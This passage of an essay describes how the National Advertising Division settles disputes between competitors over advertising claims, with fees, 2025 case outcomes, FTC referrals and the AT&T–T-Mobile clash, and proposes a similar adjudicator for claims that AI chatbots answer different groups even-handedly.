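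The rival could instead use a stricter test from the start. Dividing the 5% by 200 would leave only about a 5% chance of any false contradiction, but a gap would have to reach about 26 points to count. A model that favoured one group by 14 points on every question would usually pass. Reruns are better because they remove false alarms without hiding faults of that size.

Other testers can do this only if the rival publishes its exact prompts and the developer keeps the model available. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post for an international network of AI evaluators, similarly recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. But a company trying to embarrass a competitor has little reason to publish 190 boring findings unless it has to.

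### A place where competitors already accuse each other

American advertisers can take such accusations to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the industry founded in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. The nonprofit BBB National Programs runs it. Companies can ask NAD to decide whether a competitor's advertising is truthful, and NAD also starts cases itself.

The rules are in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025). The challenger lists every claim it disputes and pays a fee. For a standard case, the fee is $8,000 to $48,000, depending on the challenger's revenue and whether it is a member. The advertiser has 15 business days to provide evidence for its claims. Each side then gets one more written response, and both can usually meet NAD's staff before the decision. The process takes about 70 business days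 if everyone uses all the time available, but a simple dispute over a single issue can take 20.

NAD ignores any data that the challenger won't show to the advertiser. Studies must also be complete enough for an expert to evaluate, which would make it hard to submit only ten of 200 findings. An advertiser may withhold trade secrets from the challenger, but must show them to NAD and give the challenger a thorough summary.

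BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the outcomes of 143 cases. Competitors brought 106 of them, NAD started 34 and public-interest groups brought the other three.

| Outcome in 2025 | Competitors' cases | NAD's own cases |
|---|---|---|
| All claims supported | 5 | 0 |
| Some claims supported, others changed or dropped | 19 | 7 |
| Claims changed or dropped | 41 | 17 |
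| Closed for administrative reasons | 12 | 7 |
| Referred to the government | 6 | 2 |
| Follow-up on an earlier decision | 23 | 1 |

In the first three rows, competitors got at least part of what they wanted in 60 of 65 cases. This 92% success rate can't be applied to advertisements in general, because companies pay to challenge the claims they expect to defeat. NAD does reject weak accusations. Advertisers won completely in the other five cases, three of which were challenges by GuruNanda, a small oral-care company, to Procter & Gamble's Crest products. The appeal board upheld NAD in all eight appeals it heard.

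### Compliance, and a fight over the rules

NAD can't fine anyone. If an advertiser refuses to take part or ignores a decision, NAD refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive advertising. The law firm Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* cites a reported compliance rate of 97% and credits the threat of referral.

Referral to the FTC is a real threat, but it doesn't always lead to action. Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission's Handling of Referrals* covers 50 referrals between 2011 and August 2016. In 22% of them, the company went back to NAD at the FTC's suggestion, and in another 20%, FTC staff settled the matter without an investigation. In a further 22%, the staff did nothing or the outcome was unclear. Referrals fell to about five a year between 2021 and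 2024, according to Kilpatrick's *NAD 2024 Annual Report*. The 2025 figures include 12 referrals, four of which followed earlier decisions.

Large companies can also strain the system. In October 2025 AT&T launched a commercial in which actor Luke Wilson called T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises". In an accompanying press release, AT&T said that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. Companies that use NAD agree not to promote themselves with its decisions, so BBB National Programs (2025) demanded that AT&T remove the material.

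AT&T sued, arguing that it had never signed anything requiring it to follow the rules. T-Mobile then refused to take part in a case AT&T had brought against it. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* reported that in December NAD's parent organisation retracted its demand and AT&T dropped the lawsuit.

AT&T's commercial also included a mock headline calling T-Mobile the company "most challenged" for deceptive ads, based on a count of competitors' complaints. NAD's list for 2025 alone includes five AT&T challenges to T-Mobile, so AT&T had helped raise the count it was advertising. An AI company could do the same by filing dozens of complaints about a rival's chatbot and then publicising the total.

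### What an equivalent for AI would need

NAD already reviews advertising about AI. In 2025 it reviewed claims for Apple Intelligence and Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own initiative, and in both cases found some claims supported and others in need of change. In one AI case that year, a company claimed that its tool increased productivity, but its study measured only whether people felt more productive. In 2026 SafelyYou, which uses AI to detect falls in care homes, submitted data on more than 143,000 falls. NAD still found several of its claims unsupported, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*.

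But NAD judges what companies claim about their products, not what the products do. It doesn't take political or issue advertising, and it can turn away disputes that are too technical for it. A chatbot's advice isn't advertising, even if it gives ranchers and conservationists opposite advice. However, if the developer claims on its website that the chatbot treats both sides equally, that may well count as advertising, because NAD covers promotional claims on company websites. A competitor could try bringing such a case now, and the developer would have to produce its evidence.

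A body that judged the answers themselves could keep much of NAD's procedure. The challenger would register its test in advance, hand over every result and name the exact model it tested. The adjudicator would rerun the disputed questions from accounts the developer couldn't identify. The developer could reply with private evidence, such as records of how often real users get conflicting answers, and give the challenger a summary of it.

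The developer would also have to keep the disputed model running until the case ended. Seventy business days is more than three months, long enough for a company to replace the model and leave nothing to test. If the company claims that a new version has fixed the problem, the case should continue with a test of that version.

Competitors are unlikely to bring cases about faults that their own models share. The public could bring them instead, but it has barely used NAD, where no consumer complaint led to a decision in 2025. An AI adjudicator would therefore need money to start its own cases. It would also need low fees for researchers and campaign groups, because a charge of $48,000, which OpenAI could easily afford, would stop most university researchers from bringing a case.

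It would also need a better rule on publicity. NAD tries to prevent companies from advertising its decisions, but people choosing a chatbot have good reason to want its results. The adjudicator could publish every result, including the tests each model passed, and let companies quote a decision only if they also state how many charges they had filed and how many they had lost.

Finally, someone has to make AI companies take part in the checks. The FTC can pursue a company that advertises neutrality and doesn't deliver it, but a company that never promised to give everyone the same answer may not have deceived anyone. Lawmakers would have to require those companies to take part, or large customers would have to require it in their contracts.
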